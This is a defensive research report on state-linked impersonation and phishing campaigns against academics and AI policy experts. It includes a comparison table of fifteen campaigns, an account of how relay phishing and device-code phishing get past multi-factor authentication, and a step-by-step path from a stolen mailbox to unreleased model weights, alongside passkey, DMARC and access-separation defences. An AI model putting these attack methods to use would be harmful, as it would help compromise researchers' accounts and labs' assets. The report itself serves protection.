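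The United States and China are also in dispute over distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The White House and several AI companies accuse China of distilling American models. Someone with access to the right mailbox might learn how the United States planned to respond.

An attacker could still use a policy expert's account to seek access to technology by writing to people she knows at the leading AI developers. Nobody has reported that TA419 did this.

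The SugarGh0st emails of 2024 seem to have been more directly about the technology. There is only weak evidence that Chinese hackers have since moved from targeting the people who build AI to targeting the people who write rules for it. Different groups sent the emails, the numbers are tiny, and an AI company that detects an attack on its engineers may not announce it.

### No documented case at a public AI lab

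No published account of these campaigns identifies a target at a government AI institute or a public AI lab. A public AI lab here means a government, national-laboratory or publicly funded university group that builds or tests advanced AI models.

| Campaign | People approached | Where they worked | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SugarGh0st emails, May 2024 | Fewer than ten | All apparently connected to one American AI organisation | No infection reported |
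| Emails to OpenAI staff, 2024 | No figure published | OpenAI | Failed, according to OpenAI |
| False Moolenaar emails, July and August 2025 | No figure published | Government, think tanks, universities, law firms, business groups | Unclear |
| False Anthropic employee, February 2026 | One known | An American think tank | No stolen account reported |
| False Parker and Crebo-Rediker emails, July 2026 | Fewer than ten | Think tanks, universities, law firms | No stolen account reported |

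The May 2024 case comes closest. Proofpoint's *Security Brief* begins by saying that the campaign targeted American organisations involved in AI, "including those in academia, private industry, and government service". Later, it connects all the targets to one organisation. Both could be true if some recipients worked at a university or government agency and had ties to that organisation, but Proofpoint doesn't name any agency or laboratory.

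TA419 did write to people at universities, but it approached them as experts on policy. Star Blizzard appeared to target US Department of Energy facilities in 2022. The department runs national laboratories that do AI research, but the advisory that mentions the attacks does not connect the attacks with AI.

Attempts may have been made even though no case has been published. Proofpoint sees only part of the world's email. OpenAI learned about the attempt on its staff partly through a tip from another organisation, and then chose to disclose it. A government laboratory might keep the same information confidential, or might never receive the tip.

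Proofpoint's two counts, from May 2024 and July 2026, add up to fewer than 20 people, which is far too few to estimate how often attackers approach AI researchers or whether they prefer companies to public laboratories. The same pretexts would need little change to use against public laboratories. A public laboratory that releases a model or a safety test also receives questions from strangers who cannot get it to work, and its senior staff are the kind of people a real AI advisory committee would invite.

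## What the cases share and why open research invites them

Nobody has published an account of an attempt on a public AI lab, so the best guide to the risk is past cases at universities, think tanks, newsrooms and companies.

### Fifteen campaigns side by side

The table lists as sponsor the state or group that investigators or prosecutors named. Some of those judgements are much firmer than others. The last column gives only published results.

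| Sponsor and date | Persona | Lure | Sought | Technique | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 2022 | A diplomatic academy, a lawmaker's office | Official-looking email | Email logins | Fake login page | About 49 of at least 892 experts entered logins |
| North Korea (Kimsuky), 2023–2024 | Real scholars and journalists | Paid paper, interview, keynote speech | Opinions, passwords, documents | Long conversations, forged sender addresses | Some victims, no count |
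| North Korea (Diamond Sleet), 2020–2021 | Invented security researchers | Joint work on a software flaw | Unpublished exploits | Malicious code project and blog | Several infected computers |
| Iran (Charming Kitten), 2021 | Two SOAS academics | Invented conference | Email passwords | Fake login on a hijacked website | Some victims, no count |
| Iran (group unclear), 2025 | Suzanne Maloney, Patrick Clawson | Joint research | Passwords, computer access | Fake login, remote-administration software | Not published |
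| Iran (Educated Manticore), 2025 | Invented staff of real security companies | Advice, online meeting | Google accounts | Relay phishing | Probably dozens of targets, losses unknown |
| Russia (possibly the SVR), 2025 | Invented State Department official | Private consultation | Email | App-specific passwords | Keir Giles lost several accounts |
| Russia (Star Blizzard), 2023–2024 | Real colleagues | Draft to comment on | Correspondence | Relay phishing | Stolen accounts, no count |
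| Unknown (ForumTroll), 2025 | A Russian scientific library | Plagiarism report | Computer access | Malware in an archive | Not published |
| China (Song Wu, state role unproven), 2017–2021 | Real researchers and engineers | Favour for a colleague | Aerospace software | Plain request | Some recipients allegedly sent software |
| China (perhaps contractors), 2025 | ICIJ journalists, whistleblowers | Interview, leaked documents | Email access | Fake logins, app permissions | No stolen account reported |
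| Chinese-speaking group (SweetSpecter), 2024 | Users of AI tools | Complaint about a fault | Probably AI research | Malware attachment | Failed, according to OpenAI |
| China (TA415), 2025 | John Moolenaar | Draft sanctions law | Files, computer access | Remote tunnel | Unclear |
| China-aligned group (TA419), 2026 | An Anthropic employee, Lynne Parker, Heidi Crebo-Rediker | Request for feedback, committee seat | Microsoft logins | Relay phishing | No stolen account reported |
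| China-linked group (UAT-11587), 2025–2026 | Organisers of real events, among others | Invitations, legislative documents | Computer access | Malware behind a false attachment | About 350 compromised devices |

In 13 of the 15 campaigns, the attackers used the name of a real person or organisation. The exceptions are Diamond Sleet's invented researchers and the supposed users of AI tools. A target can look up a real name, and most of what they find will be true.

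Most of the lures are requests for ordinary work. Scholars comment on drafts and developers receive reports of faults, so a target who agrees is doing a normal part of her job. ForumTroll's plagiarism report is the clearest exception because it relied on fear. Several lures also matched current events. The person posing as a congressman wrote during trade talks, and the one posing as an Anthropic employee wrote during the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

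Techniques vary more by date than by country. In 2020 Kimsuky mostly used malicious attachments, but by 2026 Iranian, Russian and Chinese groups all had ways round MFA. Citizen Lab says attackers are turning to more complex deceptions because platforms block more attacks and more people use MFA and security keys. That probably explains the newer techniques, but attackers were already patient in 2021, when those who invented the SOAS conference held long conversations with their targets to steal passwords through a fairly simple fake page.

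### What each state does with a reply

The states differ more in what they want than in how they write. Kimsuky sometimes wants only the researcher's written opinion. Iranian groups usually want the researcher's account and the contacts in it, and they have pushed for phone calls and even a meeting in person. Star Blizzard has published stolen mail to embarrass its victims, which no other group in the table is known to have done.

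The Chinese cases cover the widest range of subjects, from aerospace software and trade law to exiled activists and AI policy. China's use of contractors may explain some of this range, but Iran uses contractors too, so a mixture of targets is not enough to attribute a case to China.

These differences are based on a few cases per country, and they partly reflect how each theft came to light. Leaks are meant to be public, but if a Chinese or North Korean group quietly reads an expert's mail for two years, outsiders may never learn what it wanted. For the person who receives the email, the country also matters less than the request, because the same check on the sender's identity works against groups from all of these countries.

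### What the published record misses

Companies that see only part of the traffic reported most of these cases. Proofpoint sees its customers' email, Google sees Gmail, and Microsoft sees computers that run its security software. Citizen Lab often learns of a case when a target asks for help. If a scholar receives a WhatsApp message and tells nobody, none of these organizations will know about it.

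The companies' locations also affect which cases they report. Most are in the United States or countries friendly to it, and they investigate attacks on their customers there. Only the ForumTroll case, reported by the Russian company Kaspersky, concerns scholars inside Russia. The absence of Western intelligence services from the table is therefore not evidence that they avoid such methods.

People who notice a deception are also more likely to report it. Most of the detailed conversations in the record come from targets who became suspicious, such as Kuochun Hung in Taiwan. Giles, who described his own mistake, is an exception. This distorts the list of warning signs. Misspelled names and strange office hours appear often because they are how people caught the impostors. An impersonator who avoided such mistakes would probably still be active and unreported.

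The biggest gap in the evidence is data on losses. Only the first and last rows of the table count victims across a whole campaign. In the first, about 5.5 per cent of the South Korean experts entered their logins. The comparable figure for Iran's Mabna Institute is about 8 per cent. Both figures come from mass mailings rather than campaigns that spend weeks on each person.

Even published loss figures can be misleading. In October 2026, ABC News' *Iranian national extradited to US by Montenegro over alleged $3.4B cyberattack case* (2026) reported that the Mabna attacks had caused an estimated $3.4 billion in damage. But according to the prosecutors' announcement, reproduced by Iran Watch, that is what American universities had spent to buy and access the kind of material that was taken. The universities did not lose that money, since they still have the journals they paid for.

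According to the announcement, investigation and repairs after the break-ins cost more than $20 million. Greig (2026), in *Iranian accused of hacking American universities extradited from Montenegro*, reports that the universities bore this cost, whereas the announcement connects it with attacks on companies and at least two government bodies. Amir Barati, whom Montenegro extradited, is accused of drawing up target lists and writing phishing messages. His case could let an American court test some of the evidence.

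### About 350 compromised devices in eight countries

*China-nexus UAT-11587 targets government and policy organizations across Asia with Antino backdoor* (Shen, 2026) provides a rare measure of how far such a campaign can spread. Cisco Talos found the group in March 2026 through emails sent to Taiwanese academics and think tanks, and then investigated further. The emails imitated the way Gmail displays an attachment, and a click led to malware in several stages.

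The same group had been active since at least September 2025. By July 2026 Talos had identified at least 16 "affected or targeted" institutions in eight Asian countries. According to Greig, the campaign began in the Philippines, reached India by June, and compromised about 350 devices.

If the group broke into all 16 institutions, it compromised an average of about 22 devices at each. If some of the 16 only received emails, the average for the others would be higher. Either way, an attacker who gets into an institution may also compromise people other than the one who clicked.

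Talos did not publish how many people received the emails, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the figure of 350. The confirmed or probable victims that Shen describes are government and security bodies, so the count doesn't show how many academics in Taiwan, if any, opened the false attachment.

The true total could also be higher, because the malware received its instructions through Outlook and OneDrive and its traffic could look like normal use of Microsoft 365.

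Talos has high confidence that the group is linked to China. One decoy document about Taiwan had a simplified Chinese author field and a mainland Chinese language setting, and the group's targets fit Chinese interests. Talos also found an overlap with espionage that Symantec, another security company, attributes to a group involved in cryptocurrency fraud. Symantec thought the fraud business had supplied the spies with access and servers. Talos could not confirm that connection and tracks the group separately.

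On 8 October 2026, eight days after Shen's report, Cisco Talos disclosed a different campaign against people connected with research organisations in Taiwan. The attackers posed as respected academic and policy institutions, used AI to help produce invitations based on real public events, and relayed Google logins as the targets typed them.

### Staff pages and publication lists

UT Austin argues that the openness that academic collaboration depends on "can also create an opening for exploitation". This argument combines several claims, some much better supported than others.

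The simplest reason open research invites these approaches is that academics' details are public. For an experiment on discrimination reported in *What Happens Before*, Milkman, Akinola and Chugh (2015) identified about 200,000 academics in 6,300 American doctoral programmes and chose more than 6,500 of them. They took each person's email address, rank and department from university websites. They note that such details are easy to find online for nearly every academic in the country.

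An email address is the least useful piece of this public information to an attacker. Many organisations build addresses from staff names, so an outsider can often guess one, and Star Blizzard and Charming Kitten have also written to private addresses that no staff page lists. A publication list is more useful because it shows what the target cares about, whom she works with and which draft she might plausibly receive next. It also gives an attacker material for impersonating her.

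Public information makes a convincing approach easier to prepare, but it doesn't explain why recipients believe the email. Language models also reduce the work of preparation by reading that information for the attacker. People outside universities publish much of the same kind of information on professional networking sites.

### Two in three professors answered a stranger

The same experiment is the best measure of how academics treat unknown senders. In spring 2010, Milkman and colleagues emailed 6,548 professors at 259 leading American universities. Each message came from an invented student who was thinking of applying for a doctorate and asked for ten minutes to discuss the professor's research, either that day or the following Monday. Apart from the proposed day, the messages differed only in the student's name, which suggested a particular sex and ethnic background.

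The message resembled the harmless opener used in these cases, but its purpose was different. Within a week, 67 per cent of the professors, about 4,400 people, had replied. Of those replies, 95 per cent arrived within 48 hours, and nearly all offered some help.

The professors had been writing to a student who did not exist. One of them learned this from a debriefing message, posted on Andrew Gelman's blog (2010), which read, "This email was actually from a fictional student."

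In the experiment, professors also answered white men at a higher rate than other students as a group. An impersonator can exploit this by choosing whichever name gets the most replies.

The 67 per cent figure comes from data that are 16 years old, and it measures only the first step. A professor who answers a student may still refuse to enter a password. Advising prospective students is part of a professor's job, and ten minutes is a small favour, so fewer professors might answer a request to review a long report. State hackers might also get more replies than the student did, because the student was unknown and they often use a name the target respects.

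Most importantly, the experiment had no comparison group. It shows that academics at these universities readily answered strangers in 2010, but not that they did so more readily than civil servants, lawyers or company recruiters.

### Unsolicited offers as normal business

Katherine Milkman, one of the experimenters, receives such approaches herself. "I get e-mails all the time from people who are hopefuls," she told Knowledge at Wharton. Researchers also hear from journal editors, conference organisers and journalists they have never met.

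The volume of genuine requests makes warning signs less useful. Suppose a professor receives 200 genuine requests from strangers in a year and one false one, and that a warning sign, such as a private email address, appears in 90 per cent of false requests and 10 per cent of genuine ones. She would see the sign in about 20 genuine requests and probably in the false one, so only about 4 per cent of the requests with the sign would be false. These figures are invented, but the result holds whenever genuine requests greatly outnumber false ones. After 20 false alarms, most people would stop paying attention to the sign.

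A foreign state can also exploit this custom without stealing a password. In September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned universities about the China General Technology Research Institute. MI5 says that the institute funds academic research for China's Ministry of State Security, and that more than 100 academics with links to Britain worked on its projects (Stan, *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’*, 2026). The fields include AI, cybersecurity and ways of hiding data in pictures (China Money Network, *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company*, 2026). China rejects the accusation.

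MI5 accepts that many of the people and universities involved acted in good faith, because the institute had hidden its links to the ministry. If MI5 is right, the deception was about the funder's purpose, and the academics could have checked every name and email address without discovering it. Of the mechanisms considered here, the best supported is probably that unsolicited offers are normal in research, because almost every lure in the table depends on this.

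### Private accounts, short contracts and scattered IT

Attackers exploit personal email accounts, where an employer cannot filter messages or require a security key. The NCSC says that Star Blizzard prefers them, the person impersonating Michael McManus first wrote to a personal address, and SweetSpecter wrote to both the personal and work addresses of OpenAI's staff.

Academics have a good reason to keep private email accounts, because they may lose a university address when a contract ends. A private address in a colleague's name therefore arouses little suspicion. But officials and company employees have private accounts too, and none of the investigations compares how much each group uses them for work.

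Short-term posts plausibly make impersonation easier, though there is little direct evidence that they do. Visiting fellows and doctoral students come and go, and staff pages are often out of date, so a recipient may not be able to tell whether an unfamiliar name belongs to a new colleague. Iranian hackers once used the name of someone who had left a Lebanese think tank, and TA419 used the name of a former White House official, but neither case depended on the short contracts common in universities.

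Decentralised IT has helped attackers in at least two cases. Charming Kitten put its false login page on the website of SOAS Radio, which was separate from the school's main systems. Kimsuky sent its forged 2024 New Year's invitation through a university's mail system. Both groups used a university's reputation to target people elsewhere. The published accounts do not indicate whether central control of IT would have prevented either break-in.

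### Officials and company staff fall for the same tricks

Openness may not be the main cause, because closed organisations are not obviously much safer. Talos started from emails to academics, but the victims it found were in government and security bodies. According to Iran Watch, the Mabna defendants are also accused of stealing employees' mailboxes from at least 42 American companies, 11 foreign ones and five American federal and state agencies.

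Diplomats have similar trouble with hijacked accounts and impersonation, for reasons unrelated to academic freedom. A group that Proofpoint calls TA416 repeatedly sent phishing emails from accounts belonging to one Southeast Asian diplomatic body during 2025 and 2026. In February 2026 it imitated Iceland's foreign ministry in an email to European targets.

In 2025 another group posed as a graduate student looking for work and wrote to staff at chip companies. According to Proofpoint, the malware came with a harmless decoy, the CV of a supposed materials engineer at National Taiwan University. Recruiters have to open CVs from strangers, just as professors have to answer students. Any job that involves dealing with strangers has this weakness, and universities have many such jobs.

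Phishing is also common everywhere. In the second quarter of 2026, attackers used it to get in in over half of the intrusions that Cisco Talos (2026) helped its clients investigate, up from about a third in the previous quarter. They abused or bypassed login checks in 65 per cent of the cases. These figures don't measure how often organisations are attacked, because the clients had all called for help after an attack.

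Some spies break into networks without deceiving anyone. The Hacker News (2026) describes a China-aligned group that used known flaws in internet-facing servers to break into Asian government and defence networks and those of one European NATO member. Universities would therefore still have to update their servers even if all their professors ignored messages from strangers.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than UT Austin's. Openness makes it easier for attackers to choose an academic to target, find a believable pretext and get a first reply. Nobody has shown that academics are more likely than other professionals to give up a password afterwards.

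### How openness works against an impersonator

A public staff page can help an attacker impersonate a professor, but it also gives the recipient a phone number for checking with the real one. Academics in the same field often know each other and can ask directly instead of going through a press office. Alex Engler realised that the false Lynne Parker was an impostor, and viewers exposed Diamond Sleet's faked exploit in the public comments on its video. Such checks are harder when a request seems confidential, as the one from the false Anthropic employee did.

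Openness also leaves less to steal. Song Wu allegedly needed a false identity because the software he wanted was restricted. If NASA had published it, he could have downloaded it under his own name. The same applies to an AI model whose developer has released the weights. An attacker gains most from a field where people are easy to approach but some of the work is secret, and AI research increasingly fits that description.

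### How a public AI lab compares with a university

The conditions that the evidence most strongly links to these attacks also exist at a public AI lab. Its researchers publish papers under their own names, speak at conferences and answer questions from strangers. An impostor asking for comments on an evaluation method would be hard to tell apart from the hundreds of people who write to them with genuine questions.

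The other conditions depend on what kind of lab it is:

| Condition | University AI group | National laboratory or government AI institute |
|---|---|---|
| Names and papers public | Almost always | Usually, though some staff and projects may be secret |
| Contact with strangers | Constant, including students | Frequent for senior and outward-facing staff |
| Private accounts and devices | Common | Rules may forbid them for official work |
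| Short-term staff | Many doctoral students and visitors | Fellows, contractors and secondees, often after vetting |
| IT | Often split between department, university and outside cloud services | More often central, with dedicated security staff |

No survey of public AI labs supports this comparison, which is inferred from how such institutions normally work. A government institute with strict rules may have a university partner with loose ones, and an attacker who reads the partner's mail will see both sides of their correspondence.

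Larger labs are also more exposed, because an attacker needs only one success. If each of a lab's 50 employees had a 1 per cent chance of losing an account in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one loss would be 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 40 per cent. At the 8 per cent rate alleged in the Mabna case, it would be more than 98 per cent. The real risk to each person is unknown, and the losses would not be independent, because attackers use one stolen account to reach the next. But even a small risk to each person adds up to a substantial risk for the lab, so it makes sense to plan for a stolen mailbox.

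### From one mailbox to the model weights

None of the 15 campaigns led to a reported theft of model weights. How close a stolen mailbox would bring an attacker depends on how the lab has arranged its systems. In a well-separated lab the attacker would still have to take several steps:

1. **Find another way in.** The mailbox may contain access tokens, links to shared folders or instructions for logging in to the computing cluster. If one login opens email, files and code, the attacker may already have all of these.
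2. **Reach the cluster.** Many clusters require a separate key or second proof, which is usually on the researcher's computer or phone rather than in her mail.
3. **Get permission to read the weights.** A policy adviser's account should not have it, and most engineers may not need it either.
4. **Copy the files out.** For the largest models this can take days, during which somebody may notice.

Malware lets an attacker skip part of this sequence. An attacker who controls a researcher's computer can wait for her to log in to the cluster and then use her connection. A remote tunnel like the one TA415 tried to set up on trade experts' computers would therefore be more dangerous on an AI engineer's computer than the theft of the engineer's email password.

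An attacker who hijacks a mailbox has another shortcut, which is to ask a colleague for the weights or for access. The request would resemble those in the Song case, except that it would come from the real person's address and could refer to a real project. If one engineer can grant access based on an email, the lab has much less protection than the four steps suggest.

At some university groups, a doctoral student may keep an unreleased model in a cloud folder that opens with her email login. An attacker who relays that login can download the weights immediately. The model is likely to be far smaller than a leading company's, but it could still be valuable if the group built it to study dangerous abilities.

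Many public labs hold no frontier weights, because they test other developers' models through a remote connection. Their email can still be worth stealing, since it may contain unpublished test questions, reports of weaknesses that a company has not yet fixed, and the names of people at that company who would answer an email from the lab.

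## Technical defences for accounts and email

Iranian, Russian and Chinese groups have used relay phishing to get past multi-factor authentication. Security keys and passkeys, which work in the same way, stop these attacks. A security key is a small device that the user plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. A passkey is usually stored on the phone or computer itself, and its owner unlocks it with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN.

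### Why a passkey fails on a false page

When a researcher sets up a passkey for her Microsoft account, her device creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key, gives Microsoft the public one, and records which website the pair belongs to. The private key can sign a message, while the public key can only check the signature. A later login has four steps:

1. Microsoft's site sends a challenge, a random string that it uses only once.
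2. The browser gives the device the address of the page that is asking, and the device looks for a passkey made for that site.
3. The researcher unlocks the passkey, and the device signs the challenge together with the address.
4. Microsoft checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the address is its own.

On a relay phishing page, the login fails at step 2. The attackers' server can fetch a real challenge from Microsoft and pass it on, but the browser reports the false page's address, and the device has no passkey for that address. If the page requests the Microsoft passkey anyway, the browser blocks the request. A signature from the false page would also be useless, because it would contain the wrong address. TA419's drawn Chrome window, which shows Microsoft's address in a fake address bar, doesn't change the address the browser uses. The passkey therefore protects the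 account even if the researcher believes the page is real, as long as the account accepts no weaker login method.

Other second factors lack this link to the address, although some are harder for an attacker to relay than others. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) note in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* that app codes expire after 30 to 60 seconds, whereas codes sent by text message may work for hours or days. A phone prompt can show the location and device type of whoever is logging in, which gives an attentive victim a chance to refuse.

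*An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (2026) examines the standard behind passkeys and concludes that their resistance to phishing "largely holds true". It demonstrates two ways to get around that resistance, both of which require the attackers to tamper with the victim's equipment first. In one, a corrupted device creates keys that the attackers already know. In the other, the attackers change the browser's list of trusted certificates so that the browser accepts their site as the genuine one.

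### What Google and Microsoft measured

Doerfler and colleagues, from Google and New York University, studied real attempts to break into Google accounts between February and May 2018. They looked at 50,867 extra login checks that Google showed to people using phished passwords and 453 that it showed to attackers targeting particular people. The table gives the share of checks that stopped the attacker, with 95 per cent margins of error.

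| Second proof | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the last login location | 10% (±2) | Too few cases |
| Text-message code | 96% (±1) | 76% (±6) |
| Authenticator code | 94% (±7) | Too few cases |
| Phone prompt | 99% (±1) | 90% (±9) |
| Security key | 100% (±28) | Two attacks, both stopped |

*New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019) reported that no user who relied exclusively on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing. That is true, but it is based on very few attempts. A defence that failed half the time would still stop both of two attacks a quarter of the time. The margin of 28 points for bulk phishing corresponds to only about a dozen attempts. The case for security keys therefore rests mainly on how they work, and the study is better evidence of how often text-message codes fail.

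The 76 per cent figure may overstate how well those codes protect accounts. It counts individual checks, and an attacker who failed one could try again. Successful attacks involved between one and nine checks. Thomas and Moscicki describe criminals who charged about $750 to break into an account and kept trying for a month or more. A state group that spends weeks on one scholar might succeed more often than those criminals did.

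In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) estimated that attackers took over 1.007 per cent of Microsoft business accounts without multifactor authentication (MFA) during five months of 2022, but 0.008 per cent of those with it, a reduction of 99.2 per cent. When attackers tried to use a leaked password, text-message codes failed 1.66 per cent of the time, authenticator codes 0.99 per cent and phone prompts 0.97 per cent. The researchers gave no figure for security keys. They did not assign MFA at random, so some of the difference may arise because organisations that used it were more careful in other ways.

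The two studies disagree about text-message codes mostly because they cover different attackers. According to Microsoft (2025), more than 97 per cent of the login attacks it saw between April and June 2025 were attempts to guess passwords, and only 0.24 per cent used relay phishing. Almost any second factor stops password guessing. A researcher targeted by a state group faces the rarer threat of relay phishing, so the 99 per cent figure is a poor guide to her risk.

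Universities also struggle with common attacks on accounts. Research and academia accounted for 39 per cent of the compromised logins that Microsoft observed in the first half of 2025, and for 52 per cent of attempts to break in by trying likely passwords on many accounts. The company blames scattered IT management, high turnover and patchy use of multi-factor authentication. Based on these figures, many universities probably still have accounts without it. The figures are not evidence that professors are easier to deceive than company employees, because universities run some of the largest account systems of any sector.

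Companies can also disrupt services that rent out phishing pages. Microsoft disrupted one in March 2026, and in the following quarter phishing linked to it was 92 per cent below its earlier average, according to Microsoft (2026). This mostly hurts criminals who rent their tools. TA419 had adapted a publicly available tool, so taking down a rental service would not remove it.

### What a passkey leaves open

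Thomas and Moscicki's finding applies only to people who use security keys exclusively. Many accounts accept a passkey but keep a text-message code as a fallback, and an attacker with a relay phishing page can claim that the passkey isn't working and ask for the code. Organisations keep fallbacks because people mislay their keys. In 2018, users with two-step login completed 82 per cent of checks by text message and 67 per cent by security key. Almost nobody who tried the key failed, so the rest had skipped the check or given up. Passkeys on phones have since made this less of a problem.

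Account recovery can be weaker still. In the Google study, phishers passed 8 per cent of the checks that sent a code to a backup email address, possibly because they already controlled some of those addresses. A university helpdesk that resets a login after a phone call creates a similar weakness. Passkeys that sync between devices depend on the security of the Apple, Google or other account that stores them. Keeping a spare security key in a locked drawer avoids most of these problems.

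A passkey protects only the login, so malware on the researcher's computer can still copy the session cookie afterwards. Microsoft found that malware stealing session cookies or similar tokens made up 2.4 per cent of attacks on logins in 2025, about ten times the share of relay phishing.

Several attacks use the genuine login page, where a passkey works normally and so offers no protection. Keir Giles created app-specific passwords on Google's own site, and the false whistleblowers who wrote to ICIJ asked for permission to connect an app. Device-code phishing abuses a login method meant for televisions and other devices without a proper keyboard. The attacker starts a login on his own machine and persuades the victim to type the resulting code into Microsoft's real page, which logs the attacker in.

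### Calls about a passkey that needs updating

Attackers now use the move to passkeys as a lure. Since May 2026, Microsoft has tracked break-ins that often begin with a call to an employee's personal phone. The caller claims to work for the IT helpdesk and says a passkey or other login setting needs updating at once. A link, often in a text message, leads to an address that starts with the employer's name but belongs to the attackers.

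The attackers usually use the call to steer the employee to a relay phishing page or a device-code login, not to register a passkey. Once they have access, they add their own phone number or authenticator app to the account so they can answer later checks without the victim. In one log Microsoft published, the new method appeared three minutes after the last check on the victim's phone.

Microsoft attributes these break-ins to criminal groups that steal data for extortion, and does not mention state involvement. But the method would also suit a state group. A lab is most exposed while it introduces passkeys, because its staff expect instructions. Handing out security keys in person gives staff less reason to believe such a call.

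Microsoft recommends most of the settings below, which close or narrow these gaps.

| Gap | Setting |
|---|---|
| Weaker fallback | Accept only passkeys and security keys, and remove text-message codes, authenticator codes and prompts |
| Account recovery | Register two keys for each person, and raise an alert whenever the helpdesk resets a login |
| App-specific passwords | Turn them off, along with older mail programs that need them |
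| Permissions for outside apps | Require an administrator's approval before an app can connect |
| Device codes | Block these logins except where a particular job needs them |
| Stolen sessions | Open mail and files only on computers the lab manages, and cancel all sessions after a break-in |
| An attacker's own second proof | Require an existing passkey and a managed computer before anyone can add a new login method |

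The last setting is a problem for new staff, who don't yet have a passkey to prove who they are. The lab can register their first passkey in person on the day they arrive.

### Google's Advanced Protection Program

An employer can impose these settings on work accounts but not on the private accounts that Star Blizzard, Charming Kitten and others prefer to target. For a private Google account, the simplest option is Google's Advanced Protection Program, which is free and open to anyone. It requires a passkey or security key, blocks app-specific passwords, stops most outside apps from reading mail and files, and adds checks to account recovery.

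Thomas and Moscicki recommended the programme for journalists, activists, business leaders and political campaign teams. They did not list researchers, but anyone who works on Iran, Russia, North Korea or AI policy now has much the same reason to join. The main drawbacks are slower account recovery for members who lose their keys and the loss of some third-party mail tools. Malware on a member's computer could still read her mail, and the programme cannot stop her from answering an impostor's questions.

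### How many universities enforce DMARC

With a DMARC policy of "quarantine" or "reject", an organisation asks receiving servers to act on mail that forges its exact domain. Most figures on the use of these policies come from companies that sell DMARC services and benefit from making adoption look low. Valimail's *2026 State of DMARC Report* (2026) covers .edu domains, which belong mainly to American institutions. Palisade's *Canadian postsecondary email-authentication benchmark 2026* (2026) covers Canadian colleges and universities, while Proofpoint (2026) surveyed Australian ones. dmarcian's *DMARC Implementation in Japanese Higher Education* (2026) examined nearly 1,000 Japanese domains. DMARC Advisor's *DMARC adoption amongst Jisc members* gives undated figures for members of Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, colleges and research organisations.

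| Domains | Date | Quarantine or reject | Reject alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| .edu (Valimail) | 2026 | 33% | Not given |
| Canada (Palisade) | August 2026 | 57% | Not given |
| Australia (Proofpoint) | January 2026 | 60% | 34% |
| Japan (dmarcian) | June 2026 | 5% | 2% |
| Jisc members (DMARC Advisor) | Undated | 49% | 18% |

Companies measure DMARC protection differently, so their headline figures are hard to compare. DMARC Advisor counts only "reject" as protection and calls 82 per cent of Jisc members unprotected, although nearly a third of them ask for forged mail to go to spam. Palisade's headline figure of 62 per cent leaves out institutions with no valid DMARC record, while the Canadian figure in the table includes them.

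Universities lag behind other organisations in some countries, but not all. Valimail puts the global average at 42 per cent, and figures from the Internet Society work out at about 37 per cent of all domains it observed. Universities in Canada and Australia are well above both figures. In Australia, the share of universities with a "reject" policy has risen from 18 to 34 per cent since 2024. Only the Jisc figures include research organisations, and none of the surveys reports separately on national laboratories or AI institutes.

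The delay is partly technical. Before a university asks others to block unverified mail sent in its name, it has to find every department, newsletter service and admissions system that sends mail for it, or their genuine messages will be blocked too. The University of Rhode Island needed a year to do this, and its IT department reports that the share of mail passing DMARC rose from 47 to 99.85 per cent (URI ITS, 2025). Universities also need to check their subdomains, because dmarcian found that many Japanese institutions send mail from subdomains without proper protection.

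A university also gets little direct benefit from the work, which one of dmarcian's Japanese customers called an "altruistic approach to security". That may explain some of the reluctance, and is a reason for funders or governments to require the work.

### Which approaches these defences would have stopped

DMARC would have stopped very few of the documented approaches, because most attackers wrote from their own addresses. Of the ten approaches in the table, a strict policy would have affected only Kimsuky's forged invitation. A login that accepts only passkeys or security keys would have protected the account in three cases and blocked part of the attack in a fourth.

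| Approach | DMARC "reject" at the impersonated organisation | Login by passkey or security key only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimsuky's forged workshop invitation, 2024 | Would probably have blocked it | No help if the expert only answers questions |
| Kimsuky's policy questions from webmail | No | No |
| False SOAS conference, 2021 | No, sent from Gmail | Yes |
| False Suzanne Maloney, 2025 | No, sent from Gmail | Yes against the login page, no against the remote-administration software |
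| False Israeli security analysts, 2025 | No | Yes |
| False State Department official, 2025 | No, sent from Gmail | Only if the account also blocked app-specific passwords |
| Song Wu's alleged requests for software | No | No |
| False whistleblowers writing to ICIJ, 2025 | No forged domain reported | Only if the account also restricted outside apps |
| False John Moolenaar, 2025 | No, sent from webmail | No |
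| False Lynne Parker and Heidi Crebo-Rediker, 2026 | No forged domain reported | Yes |

A lab with the resources for only one project this year should start by securing its logins. A well-known lab should still set a strict DMARC policy to help protect its correspondents from email that forges its domain.

### Separate logins for mail, code and model weights

Malware and requests for files get past both defences, so a lab also needs to limit what one deceived person can expose. Microsoft's timeline of one of the 2026 break-ins shows the attackers listing the applications that the victim could use two minutes after the first sign-in. From the eleventh minute, they requested mail and shared files. By the sixteenth, they had logged in to a portal for internal applications and remote desktops, and to another internal system. Microsoft could not confirm that they had opened a remote desktop.

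They could move this quickly because of single sign-on, which lets one login open many services. Single sign-on has real advantages, since a lab can require passkeys everywhere at once and shut out an intruder with one action. The lab can keep it for everyday work and put its most valuable systems behind something else. Microsoft (2026) lists "tiered administration", which means using separate accounts for the most powerful tasks, among the best safeguards, together with passkeys and strict control of privileged access. It does not discuss model weights, but the same principle could work as follows at an AI lab:

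| What the lab is protecting | Login | Computer | Extra control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail and ordinary documents | Everyday account with a passkey | Managed laptop | No weights or access tokens in mail or shared folders |
| Code repositories | A fresh check with a security key | Managed laptop or separate development machine | Tokens that expire quickly and open one project |
| Unreleased model weights | A second account with its own security key, for the few people who need it | A machine without email or ordinary web browsing | Two people must approve any copy that leaves the cluster |

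Separate computers matter as much as separate logins. If an engineer reads her mail and manages model weights on the same laptop, an attacker with a remote tunnel like TA415's could use her open session even if she has a second security key.

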